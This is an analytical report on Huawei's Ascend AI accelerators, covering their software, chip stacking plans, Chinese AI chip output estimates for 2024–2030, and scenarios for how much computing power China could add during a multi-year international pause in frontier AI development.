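Developers who use Nvidia's chips work with CUDA, a collection of software that turns a model into instructions, divides the work among the chips and schedules the traffic between them. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind. Software can affect performance as much as a generation of hardware. On one of Nvidia's racks, at the same speed for each user, one software package produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and another produced 9,228.

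Earlier Ascend chips were hard to program because they applied one instruction to a whole block of data at a time. CUDA programs instead divide the work among many small threads that can follow different paths. The 950 supports both styles, which should make it easier to adapt software written for Nvidia. Huawei set aside some of the die for this even though it was making the die smaller.

Huawei also wants outside developers to help build CANN. Xu promised to publish most of its source code by the end of 2025, but only to open the interfaces of its compiler, which translates programs into the chip's instructions. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) announced a technical committee to steer the project. A year later Wang counted 5,270 monthly active developers, which is few for a company that hopes to replace Nvidia in China.

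Nvidia's software became so good partly because the best AI companies kept finding its weak points. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei's software, and the shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a strong reason to. They may also be more willing than American companies to share details of their models. This process has begun with running trained models, where a failure does little harm. It will be slower for training as long as developers can still get Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

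### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, the two-layer stacking already in its Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip, in Ascend processors from 2030. A signal can pass to the other layer instead of crossing the die, which saves time and energy. Huawei reports that the phone chip uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed.

Memory and network connections sit along the edges of an AI processor, so doubling a die's width and height quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for data connections. Stacking a second layer of arithmetic circuits makes this imbalance worse. Huawei therefore also wants to place memory directly above or below the processor, where connections could cover the whole surface.

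Heat is one reason that Huawei is starting with phones. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 7 watts per square centimetre for a chip the size of the Kirin 9020. An Ascend draws hundreds of watts. If its 800 mm² of processor silicon used 600 watts, that would be 75 watts per square centimetre, and folding it into half the area would double that to 150. Heat from one layer would also have to pass through the other to reach the cooler. Supplying power would be harder too, since some of the current must pass through one layer to reach the other.

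Defects also ruin far more stacks when the dies are large, and large dies are harder to align and more likely to warp. Phone chips are good practice for Huawei, because it sells tens of millions of phones and plans several generations of folded phone chips before the first folded Ascend.

Export controls on bonding equipment will matter more if Huawei adds a third layer, which Epoch thinks it needs to reach its density goal for 2031. Nvidia may reach that density first anyway. Its Feynman chip, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's 1.6nm-class process. With two such layers, it would have nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre as an Ascend 970.

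### Which Ascends are frontier-grade

No Ascend chip is frontier-grade in the strict sense of matching Nvidia's best chip of the year, and none on the roadmap is likely to be. Epoch AI expected the Ascend 970 to come close to the B200, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024. That would leave Huawei about four years behind in 2028.

Epoch made this comparison before Huawei changed the 970's targets. Huawei has since raised the chip's planned 4-bit speed from 8 to 14 PFLOPS, slightly more than the B300's, and lowered its planned 8-bit speed from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS. Based on these targets, Huawei would be about three years behind for running models in 4-bit form but still about four years behind for 8-bit training. The 980 would reach 80% of Rubin's 4-bit speed in 2029, again about three years behind.

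Huawei plans to catch up in memory bandwidth. The 960DT would pass the B300 in early 2027, and the 980 would have 1.7 times Rubin's bandwidth. These are the targets China is least able to meet alone. If the 980 has 16 memory stacks, each must deliver 2.4 terabytes per second, more than twice what each stack delivers in the 950DT. Even the 960DT will reportedly use mostly South Korean memory.

The loose sense asks only whether a developer could train a frontier model with enough of the chips. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, lasts 100 days and achieves 30% of the chips' peak speed:

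*950DTs needed = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 193,000*

The same run would take about 73,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. A developer would therefore need 2.6 950DTs to match each H100, compared with two based on peak speeds alone. If weaker software held the 950DTs to 15% of their peak speed, the run would take 386,000 of them, more than Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 with Chinese and smuggled memory combined.

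The 950DT probably qualifies in this loose sense. It has the 8-bit format, bandwidth and network that large training runs need, but Huawei still has to show that an outside developer can finish one on it. The 910C is less likely to qualify, given DeepSeek's experience, and the 950PR's memory is too slow for much of the work. The 960DT would be the most likely to qualify, since developers have already trained frontier models on H100s, which are about as fast. To make a version of it alone, China would first need to replace the foreign memory with its own.

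## Estimates of yearly output, 2024 to 2030

Huawei will probably ship 1.2 to 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025. Other Chinese designers will ship roughly another million, most of them weaker. Few of these accelerators contain Chinese HBM, and forecasts for the rest of the decade depend mainly on how quickly that changes.

### The published estimates

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarizes a September 2025 Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans for 2026. Epoch AI cites a later Wall Street Journal report on how many units Huawei expects to ship in 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main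 results of the newest count, which the market research firm IDC made for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Source and date | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | Ascend units shipped, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips Huawei could make |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 300,000 | 910C units only |
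| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Units shipped, including 653,000 910Cs |
| 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Units produced |
| First half of 2026 | IDC, October 2026 | 572,000 | Huawei accelerators shipped in China |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that CXMT's memory would allow |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2025 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plan, including dies in stock |
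| 2026 | JP Morgan, 2025 | 800,000–850,000 dies | Dies from Chinese factories, counted at 700 mm² each |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, 2026 | 1.5 million | Units Huawei expects to ship |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million units, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Production with memory from all sources |
| 2028 | Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Production with Chinese HBM only |
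| 2030 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 12–18 million H100-equivalents | Optimistic case with Chinese HBM only |

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, including those in the 910Cs. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs would take 1.2 million and leave at most 400,000 for other Ascend chips. If all of those went into single-die 910Bs, the plan would come to about a million units.

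The estimates for 2025 differ more. Bloomberg's sources implied about 300,000 910Cs, less than half of Patel and colleagues' figure. IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators of all types in the first half of that year, so Patel and colleagues' total of 805,000 requires about 500,000 in the second half. That is possible, since Huawei was expanding quickly. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 only weakly confirms that total, because Epoch takes its estimate of the foreign memory stockpile from Patel and colleagues.

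### The make-up of Huawei's 2026 output

Epoch based its estimate for 2026 on how many accelerators each source of memory would support. It counted either version of the 950 as about 0.51 H100-equivalents and the 910C as 0.79.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 23 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, possibly Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | 1.6% |
| 910C | Foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.5% |
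| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.5% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |

Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges. The accelerators with Chinese HBM provide one H100-equivalent for every 190 from Nvidia.

The 910C makes up 29% of the units but 39% of the computing power. Huawei would need about 670,000 extra 950DTs in 2027 to replace the 910C once the old memory runs out.

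Half of Epoch's total, the 750,000 950PRs, is a Huawei production target reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch points out that its total matches the Wall Street Journal's, but the Journal was also reporting Huawei's expectations, so the match is poor evidence that Huawei will meet them.

Huawei's revenue gives a rough check on these unit estimates. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders already received, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. That is roughly $9,300 per unit in 2025 and, with 1.5 million units, $8,000 in 2026. A lower average makes sense if half the units are 950PRs, which have less silicon and cheaper memory than the 910C. At $9,300 per unit, $12 billion would mean about 1.3 million units.

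IDC's count is better evidence because it covers accelerators that Huawei has actually shipped. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei has to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. It achieved an increase of about that size in 2025, by Patel and colleagues' total. Tom's Hardware also expected full-scale 950PR shipments only in the second half. But if Huawei shipped just 10% more in the second half than in the first, the year's total would be 1.2 million.

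Weak demand is unlikely to cause a shortfall. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough Ascends to meet demand. In October, Zhang Mingxing, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who co-founded a company that sells access to AI models, said that buyers would use up almost every Chinese AI chip that factories can make (金融界, *多家国产AI芯片公司三季报营收高增，章明星称“国产芯片不愁卖*, 2026).

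### Are 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM plausible?

The autumn reports on CXMT make Epoch's estimate of 240,000 look too high. To reach it, Huawei would need 1.2 million working stacks of Chinese memory, including those lost in packaging, and nearly all of them would have to come from wafers started by about July 2026. CXMT's HBM3E cannot have contributed much, since Popa reported in late October that even limited production had not begun.

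That leaves HBM3, which CXMT has also struggled to make, or a custom design. If CXMT is six months behind SemiAnalysis's forecast, Huawei had enough Chinese HBM for at most 170,000 950DTs. The true number could easily be below 100,000, since the higher figure assumes the production line ran at its planned rate from the delayed start.

DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 950DTs does not necessarily support a higher estimate, because DeepSeek could receive them over many months and some may contain foreign memory.

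Cutting the 240,000 to 100,000 would lower Huawei's total to 1.36 million units and about 810,000 H100-equivalents, only 8% less. But output with Chinese HBM would fall from 121,000 H100-equivalents to about 50,000.

### The other Chinese designers

IDC's market shares imply that a total of about 2 million AI accelerators were shipped in China in the first half of 2026. IDC reported the unit figures for Nvidia and Huawei. The others are calculated from the market shares, so rounding alone could make each off by about 10,000 units.

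| Company | Share | Units, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | About 380,000 |

Nvidia's large share is surprising because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that its share of this market had fallen to zero. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) says that IDC does not specify which Nvidia products it counted. The total may therefore include some far less powerful than an H100.

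Cambricon is the best documented of Huawei's rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that the company wanted to more than triple its 2025 output, and that up to 300,000 of the 500,000 would be its best chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Cambricon is very unlikely to make that many. Its first-half revenue was 5.99 billion yuan, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026). It shipped about 100,000 accelerators, so it earned roughly 60,000 yuan ($8,900) in revenue per chip. At that rate, its full-year revenue target of 13.5 billion yuan would mean 225,000 accelerators, less than half the 500,000 goal.

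Cambricon may still meet its revenue target. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* reports third-quarter revenue of 3.53 billion yuan, a record. To reach the target, Cambricon needs another 3.97 billion in the fourth quarter. That would be a rise of 12.5%, and revenue rose by 13.5% in the third quarter. Popa's report that sales "missed expectations" as chip supply tightened therefore means that they fell short of what investors had hoped for.

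Cambricon's inventory suggests that its shortage is uneven. It may have plenty of one part while it waits for another, though its accounts don't identify the parts. The company held goods and materials worth 11.7 billion yuan at the end of September, up from 4.9 billion nine months earlier, according to *明年芯片出货超100万颗* (可, 2026). It also wrote down about 500 million yuan, mainly on raw materials it had stockpiled but not yet used. Its chairman, Chen Tianshi, told investors that the company had never discussed the figure of 1 million chips for 2027 that had been circulating in the market.

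Smaller designers are growing faster from a low base. 金融界 reports that Moore Threads and MetaX each had third-quarter revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan, up roughly nineteenfold on the year before for Moore Threads and almost fivefold for MetaX. If they earned as much per chip as Cambricon, each would be selling about 25,000 accelerators a quarter, or 2% to 3% of the market, which fits with IDC's ranking not naming them.

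### A total for all of China

Adding up the designers' targets would overstate China's output, because Huawei and Cambricon are counting on some of the same SMIC wafers and CXMT memory. Shipment figures avoid this double counting, since a shipped accelerator already has its parts. Chinese companies shipped at least 940,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, or 1.3 million if everything in IDC's remaining 19% was also Chinese.

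If Huawei ships 1.2 to 1.5 million units over the full year and the other designers ship twice as many as they did in the first half, China's total would be about 2 to 3 million. The range is wide mostly because of the unnamed companies.

The total in computing power depends less on the other designers' chips than the total in units does. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of Chinese-designed AI chips. If the estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei is right, the national total is 1.1 million. The other designers' 0.8 to 1.5 million units would average 0.15 to 0.3 of an H100 each. Many of them may be small chips for running trained models, like the 200,000 less advanced chips in Cambricon's target.

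These totals include accelerators with foreign parts. If Huawei took 80% of the memory stacks stockpiled before the export controls, other designers could have had about 2.6 million. That is enough for roughly 350,000 accelerators, at six stacks each and an 80% packaging yield. Some companies may also have had processor dies left over from TSMC or Samsung.

Memory gives a firmer limit on what China made alone. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT's:

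*Huawei's supply = 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85 of CXMT's output, enough for 240,000 950DTs*

*China's supply = 1 + 0.10 = 1.10 of CXMT's output, enough for about 310,000*

All Chinese designers together could therefore have made the equivalent of 310,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, or 157,000 H100-equivalents. Designers other than Huawei account for only about 70,000 of the 310,000, so Cambricon would have needed foreign memory, or something other than HBM, to make 300,000 advanced accelerators. If Huawei had enough Chinese HBM for only 170,000 950DTs, the national total would be 220,000, or 111,000 H100-equivalents.

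The 950PR raises China's domestic-only output considerably. If all 750,000 chips contain Chinese memory, that output is about 490,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents, plus whatever the other designers make without HBM. Roughly half of the computing power in China's 2026 chips would then come from domestic chips, but mostly ones designed for reading prompts.

### Forecasts to 2028

Epoch expects Huawei to produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about eight times as much as in 2026. Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million in 2028, about 100 times Huawei's output, down from almost 200 times in 2026.

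Chinese memory production closes most of the gap in Epoch's model, while chip design reopens part of it. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times to about 9 times:

*2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197*

*2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100*

The 2028 figure also depends on how much CXMT improves its HBM yield. If Huawei puts all its Chinese-made HBM into chips like the 960DT, with 288 GB each, SemiAnalysis's wafer projection implies about 600,000 H100-equivalents at a 25% yield and 1.7 million at 70%. Reaching 1 million would require a yield of about 42%.

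Huawei's total output in 2028 could be well above 1 million even if this forecast is right, because the forecast leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Epoch saw no sign that Huawei would use slower memory again, but the company has since announced the 960PR. That chip has 192 GB of memory and 2.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the same ratio of bandwidth to capacity as the 950PR, so it probably uses the same kind of memory. Another 750,000 chips of this type would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents, if SMIC could supply the dies.

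### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch's rough estimate for 2030, which its researchers describe as one scenario, is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that Chinese companies can start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 GB of memory and a 4-bit speed of 16 PFLOPS.

Output would have to grow 12- to 18-fold in two years. HBM wafers account for a factor of about 5.5, rising from 110,000 a month at the end of 2028 to 600,000. Most of the rest comes from the 980, which would have about three times as much computing power per gigabyte as the 960DT if its 8-bit speed were half its 4-bit speed.

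Several of these assumptions are generous. Huawei has since announced an 8-bit speed of 7.2 PFLOPS for the 980, slightly less than the 8 implied by Epoch's figure. Epoch itself cites estimates of 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month for China in 2030, and considers a tenfold increase in CXMT's HBM wafers reasonable, which would mean about 300,000 a month. The next table changes these assumptions and keeps the rest of Epoch's calculation.

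| Case for 2030 | HBM wafers a month, end of year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's optimistic case | 600,000 | 12–18 million |
| With the 980's announced speed | 600,000 | 11–16 million |
| Also with 1.4 million DRAM wafers | 420,000 | 8–11 million |
| Also with only CXMT's tenfold increase | 300,000 | 5–8 million |

Processor wafers could limit output before memory did. If the 980 needs as many transistors as the 950 for the same speed, and N+4 packs them 20% more densely, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take 83,000 to 124,000 wafers a month at a 35% die yield. At 74%, the yield implied by Huawei's reported goal for the 910C, they would take 39,000 to 58,000. China aims to process 100,000 wafers a month for all its advanced chips, including those in phones, by early 2028 and at least 500,000 by 2030. Processor wafers would therefore be the limit only if China fell far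 short of its 2030 goal, which is quite possible because the goal requires an implausibly fast expansion.

### Why some forecasts are higher

The most optimistic forecasts often don't measure production. For example, Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' expectations for market share, which can rise without any increase in output. If Nvidia had sold nothing in China in the first half of 2026, Chinese companies would have had at least 71% of the remaining market with the same number of chips.

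Forecasts in dollars are also consistent with very different amounts of computing power. Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese AI chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030. At $20,000 to $32,000 per chip, roughly what a 950DT costs, that would buy 2.1 to 3.4 million chips. If each were as fast as a 980, they would equal 8 to 12 million H100s, within the range of the adjusted cases above.

Analysts disagree about how much of CXMT's capacity could go to HBM. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China could "easily" make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafers. At 150,000 wafers a month and a 25% yield, CXMT would make about 29 million stacks a year, enough for 5.9 million 950DTs or 3 million H100-equivalents. That is three times Epoch's figure for 2028. But Patel and colleagues noted that CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its lines. They were describing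 what its wafer capacity would allow, while Epoch's figure follows a forecast of what the company will do.

Their figure of more than 5 million 910Cs for 2026, worth about 4 million H100-equivalents, is similar. It is what SMIC could make if HBM were unlimited. Zhang is closer to Epoch. He expects China's shortage of chip capacity to ease only in 2028 or 2029, when new production lines open.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

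Forecasts of Huawei's total output have mostly been too low. Kessler's limit of 200,000 for 2025 was about a quarter of the later estimates, and IDC's count for the first half of that year exceeded it. Huawei's use of foreign dies and memory probably explains much of the error. For accelerators made entirely from Chinese parts, 200,000 would have been a high estimate.

Patel and colleagues called that figure far too low, but were too pessimistic about 2026. They expected that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer Ascends than in 2025, and in any case fewer than a million. But Huawei's shipments rose by up to 90% in the first half of 2026. The foreign memory lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and Huawei designed the 950PR around memory they considered unsuitable for leading models. The plan Bloomberg reported, for about a million units, also looks low, since Huawei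 shipped more than half that number in six months.

Forecasts for Chinese-made parts have instead been too high. CXMT missed its schedule for HBM3, and Epoch's forecast of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM will probably prove too high. Grunewald and Akula's forecast of 600,000 for 2026 was further off. Cambricon's target also assumed that its supply of wafers and memory would grow faster than it seems to have grown.

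Both errors arose because Huawei made up for delays in Chinese HBM with foreign parts and slower memory, so its shipments grew even while CXMT fell behind. A forecast that extrapolates from Huawei's past shipments to 2028 will therefore overestimate what China can make without foreign memory, unless CXMT's yields improve quickly or chips like the 960PR prove useful for more than reading prompts.

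## What China could add during a multi-year pause

If other countries stopped frontier AI development in January 2027, Chinese factories could make chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in a two-year pause, 5 million in three years and 25 million in five. These totals come from a middle scenario with no foreign dies or memory. The five-year total is less than 8 million in a low scenario and 57 million in a high one.

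Published forecasts of Chinese chip output assume no pause in the rest of the world, so the three scenarios are original calculations. They combine outside estimates of wafers, yields and chip speeds with assumptions about the years after 2028.

### Three sets of assumptions

Each year's output is the smaller of two limits, one set by memory and the other by processor dies:

*memory limit = HBM wafers × 1,572 GB × HBM yield × 0.80 ÷ GB per chip × H100-equivalents per chip*

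*processor limit = processor wafers × 143 dies × die yield ÷ 2 × 0.80 × 0.505*

A memory wafer would hold 1,572 GB if all 524 of its 3 GB dies worked. The 0.80 in both formulas is the share of packages that pass their final test. The processor formula applies Ascend 950 figures to every wafer. Huawei uses 950 dies in pairs, and each pair is equivalent to 0.505 of an H100. A faster Ascend needs proportionally more silicon, so the result also holds for later chips on the same process. A wafer of 970 or 980 dies provides 20% more H100 equivalents because SMIC's N+4 process is denser.

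The totals cover all Chinese designers and assume that the others use memory as productively as Huawei does. They also assume enough packaging capacity. The scenarios differ as follows:

- In the low scenario, CXMT's HBM runs a year behind the forecast by Wang and colleagues, and Huawei's new chips slip with it. AI chips never get more than 20,000 processor wafers a month, and 35% of dies work. China uses no foreign parts.
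- In the middle scenario, CXMT keeps to that forecast through 2028. It then adds HBM capacity of 45,000 wafers a month each year, the same increase as in 2028, and XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. AI chips get 10,000 more processor wafers a month each year, less than a third of SMIC's recent expansion across all products. Half of the dies work, and China again uses no foreign parts.
- In the high scenario, China reaches Epoch AI's optimistic figure of 600,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2030 and then stops expanding. AI chips get 20,000 more processor wafers a month each year, and 60% of dies work. Until processors run short, Huawei also makes 750,000 chips a year with slower Chinese memory, and smuggled HBM adds 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is two and a half times Epoch's speculative estimate for smuggled HBM in 2026.

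Memory takes five months to go from a new wafer to a finished accelerator, and a processor takes eight. The table therefore shows the average number of wafers per month that go into chips finished in each year.

| Scenario and input | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: HBM wafers a month | 10,000 | 35,000 | 67,000 | 114,000 | 164,000 |
| Low: HBM yield | 20% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
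| Low: processor wafers a month | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Low: HBM chip | 950DT | 950DT | 960DT | 960DT | 970 |
| Middle: HBM wafers a month | 35,000 | 67,000 | 114,000 | 164,000 | 213,000 |
| Middle: HBM yield | 25% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Middle: processor wafers a month | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Middle: HBM chip | 950DT | 960DT | 960DT | 970 | 980 |
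| High: HBM wafers a month | 35,000 | 67,000 | 125,000 | 284,000 | 561,000 |
| High: HBM yield | 30% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| High: processor wafers a month | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| High: HBM chip | 950DT | 960DT | 970 | 980 | 980 |

The 950DT is the 96 GB version. The other chips' memory and speed figures come from Huawei's latest plans, as reported by ServerNews. Those plans include figures for the 980, which had no published specifications when Epoch AI made its estimate for 2030. In the middle scenario for 2029, for example, 114,000 memory wafers a month at a 50% yield supply 860 million GB in working packages. That is enough for 3 million 960DTs, each worth about one H100. The processor wafers would have been enough for 6.9 million H100-equivalents, so memory limits production.

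### The results

All figures are in millions, and totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Two years | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, units | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Low, H100-equivalents | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Middle, units | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
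| Middle, H100-equivalents | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 25.4 |
| High, units | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 22.3 |
| High, H100-equivalents | 1.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 56.9 |

The number of units falls in some years because Huawei moves to chips with more silicon, so each wafer makes fewer of them.

Memory limits chip output in every scenario through 2029. Processors become the limit in 2030 in the low and high scenarios and in 2031 in the middle one. From then on, extra memory of any kind won't raise output unless SMIC also makes more dies.

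The results fit Epoch AI's forecasts, which cover only Huawei. Under Epoch's assumptions for 2028, Huawei gets about 68% of Chinese HBM. That share of the middle scenario's 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2028 is just under 1 million, which matches Epoch's forecast. The same share of the high scenario's 20 million in 2030 is 13.6 million, within Epoch's range of 12 to 18 million. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 1 million in 2028 to 15 million in 2030 would give about 4 million in 2029. Huawei's share of the high scenario's HBM chips that year is 4.9 million, so the high scenario grows slightly faster at first.

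Two published figures for the next year or so are higher than the high scenario's 2.6 million units. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a deliberately aggressive case in which Huawei alone makes 4 million chips in 2027, and calculated that this would still be only 2% of Nvidia's computing power. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article on China's chip industry, gives an upper bound of 3 million AI chips a year, from 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each. But 100,000 wafers is the article's estimate of monthly capacity, which would give 3 million dies a month, so the yearly figure makes sense only if AI chips get about 8,300 wafers a month. Neither figure accounts for the memory shortage.

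The low and middle scenarios deserve more weight than the high one, because Chinese-made memory has so far arrived later than forecasters expected. If CXMT is six months behind and doesn't catch up, the middle scenario's two-year total falls from 2.1 million to about 1.5 million. Output in later years depends more on Huawei's designs. If Huawei were still putting Chinese memory into the 960DT in 2030 instead of the 970, the middle scenario's output that year would fall from 7.8 million to 4.3 million.

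Some of the 12 million chips in the high scenario's three-year total have slower memory and are not frontier-grade, even in the loose sense of being usable for training. Excluding them leaves 10 million.

### Why a longer pause adds so much more

In the middle scenario, a five-year pause would give China 12 times as much new computing power as a two-year pause. The fourth year alone would add 7.8 million H100-equivalents, more than the first three years combined.

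This happens whenever output grows by a large factor each year. If output multiplies by *g* every year, the last year's share of a long total is roughly:

*share of the last year ≈ 1 − 1/g*

When output doubles every year, about half the total is produced in the last year. Output in the middle scenario roughly doubles each year, and 49% of its five-year total is produced in 2031. On the steeper path, where output rises from 1 million in 2028 to 15 million in 2030, three quarters of the three-year total is produced in 2030.

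The start date matters for the same reason. In the middle scenario, China would add 23 million H100-equivalents during a three-year pause that began in January 2029, four and a half times as many as during one that began in January 2027, because the later pause would cover the years of highest output.

Early in a pause, China could do little to raise its output. If CXMT started more HBM wafers in January 2027, the first additional accelerators would come out around June. An additional processor wafer started the same month would be ready in September. Most of the chips China finishes in 2027 will come from wafers, machines and contracts that already exist, whatever other countries decide.

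### Compared with Nvidia's output and China's existing computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. China's three-year total in the middle scenario is 22% of that, or less than three months of Nvidia's production. Its five-year total is slightly more than Nvidia's 2026 shipments.

The new chips look more significant next to what China already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every known source and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

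| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies need and also reached 2.8 million. Its author had not seen the other result, but he describes his method as less precise, so the match only modestly supports the figure.

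About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents are in China. That figure could be too low because it may undercount smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts those at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using the 660,000 median raises the total in China to about 2 million. Chinese designers probably added another 1.1 million in 2026, partly with foreign memory. China will therefore enter 2027 with about 3 million, not counting the Nvidia chips that arrived in 2026.

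During a two-year pause, China would increase this stock by 28% in the low scenario, 70% in the middle one and 130% in the high one. After five years in the middle scenario, it would have made eight times as much new computing power as it started with. If 5% of the chips failed permanently each year, the five-year total would be only 6% lower, because most of the chips would be new.

China could also lose computing power in a pause. If other countries stopped renting chips to Chinese companies, as the US licensing rule of November 2026 already allows in many cases, those companies would lose access to up to 1 million H100-equivalents. In the middle scenario, Chinese factories would need until about March 2028 to replace them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, given the delay in sending data abroad. That objection seems weak, because during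 training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

### A published model of catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the closest published analysis of a country that keeps developing AI during a pause, though it doesn't estimate chip output. In one scenario, the leader stops and a follower six months behind continues. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it catches up in 12 months. If both countries paused and the follower secretly broke the agreement two years later, it would catch up in less than six months, because computing power would have kept growing in the meantime.

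Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years. In the middle scenario, the stock inside China grows only 1.7-fold in that time. In Gan's model, a country must quadruple its research computing to double its research speed, so 16-fold growth makes research four times as fast, while 1.7-fold growth makes it only 1.3 times as fast. If China relied on its own chips, it would lose much of the speed-up that shortens Gan's catch-up time. The first 12 months would change less, because the follower depends mostly on the leader's ideas at that stage.

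### How many training clusters the chips could fill

Epoch AI projected that the largest AI data centres, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Abilene site, would each reach 1.0 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents by November 2026. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 in January.

On paper, 5.1 million H100-equivalents would fill five such sites. The real number is lower for three reasons:

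- Developers need chips to serve customers. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half of the new chips are therefore available for research and training.
- Systems with more chips have more failures. A 10% allowance covers repairs and spares beyond what an Nvidia cluster needs.
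- Huawei's chips reach less of their peak speed. If they run at 30% in training and Nvidia's at 40%, a Chinese cluster does 75% of the work.

*usable share = 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 0.34*

China would therefore need new chips equivalent to about 3 million H100s for each million-H100 training cluster. The failure allowance and the 30% are assumptions, because Huawei hasn't published measurements from runs of this size.

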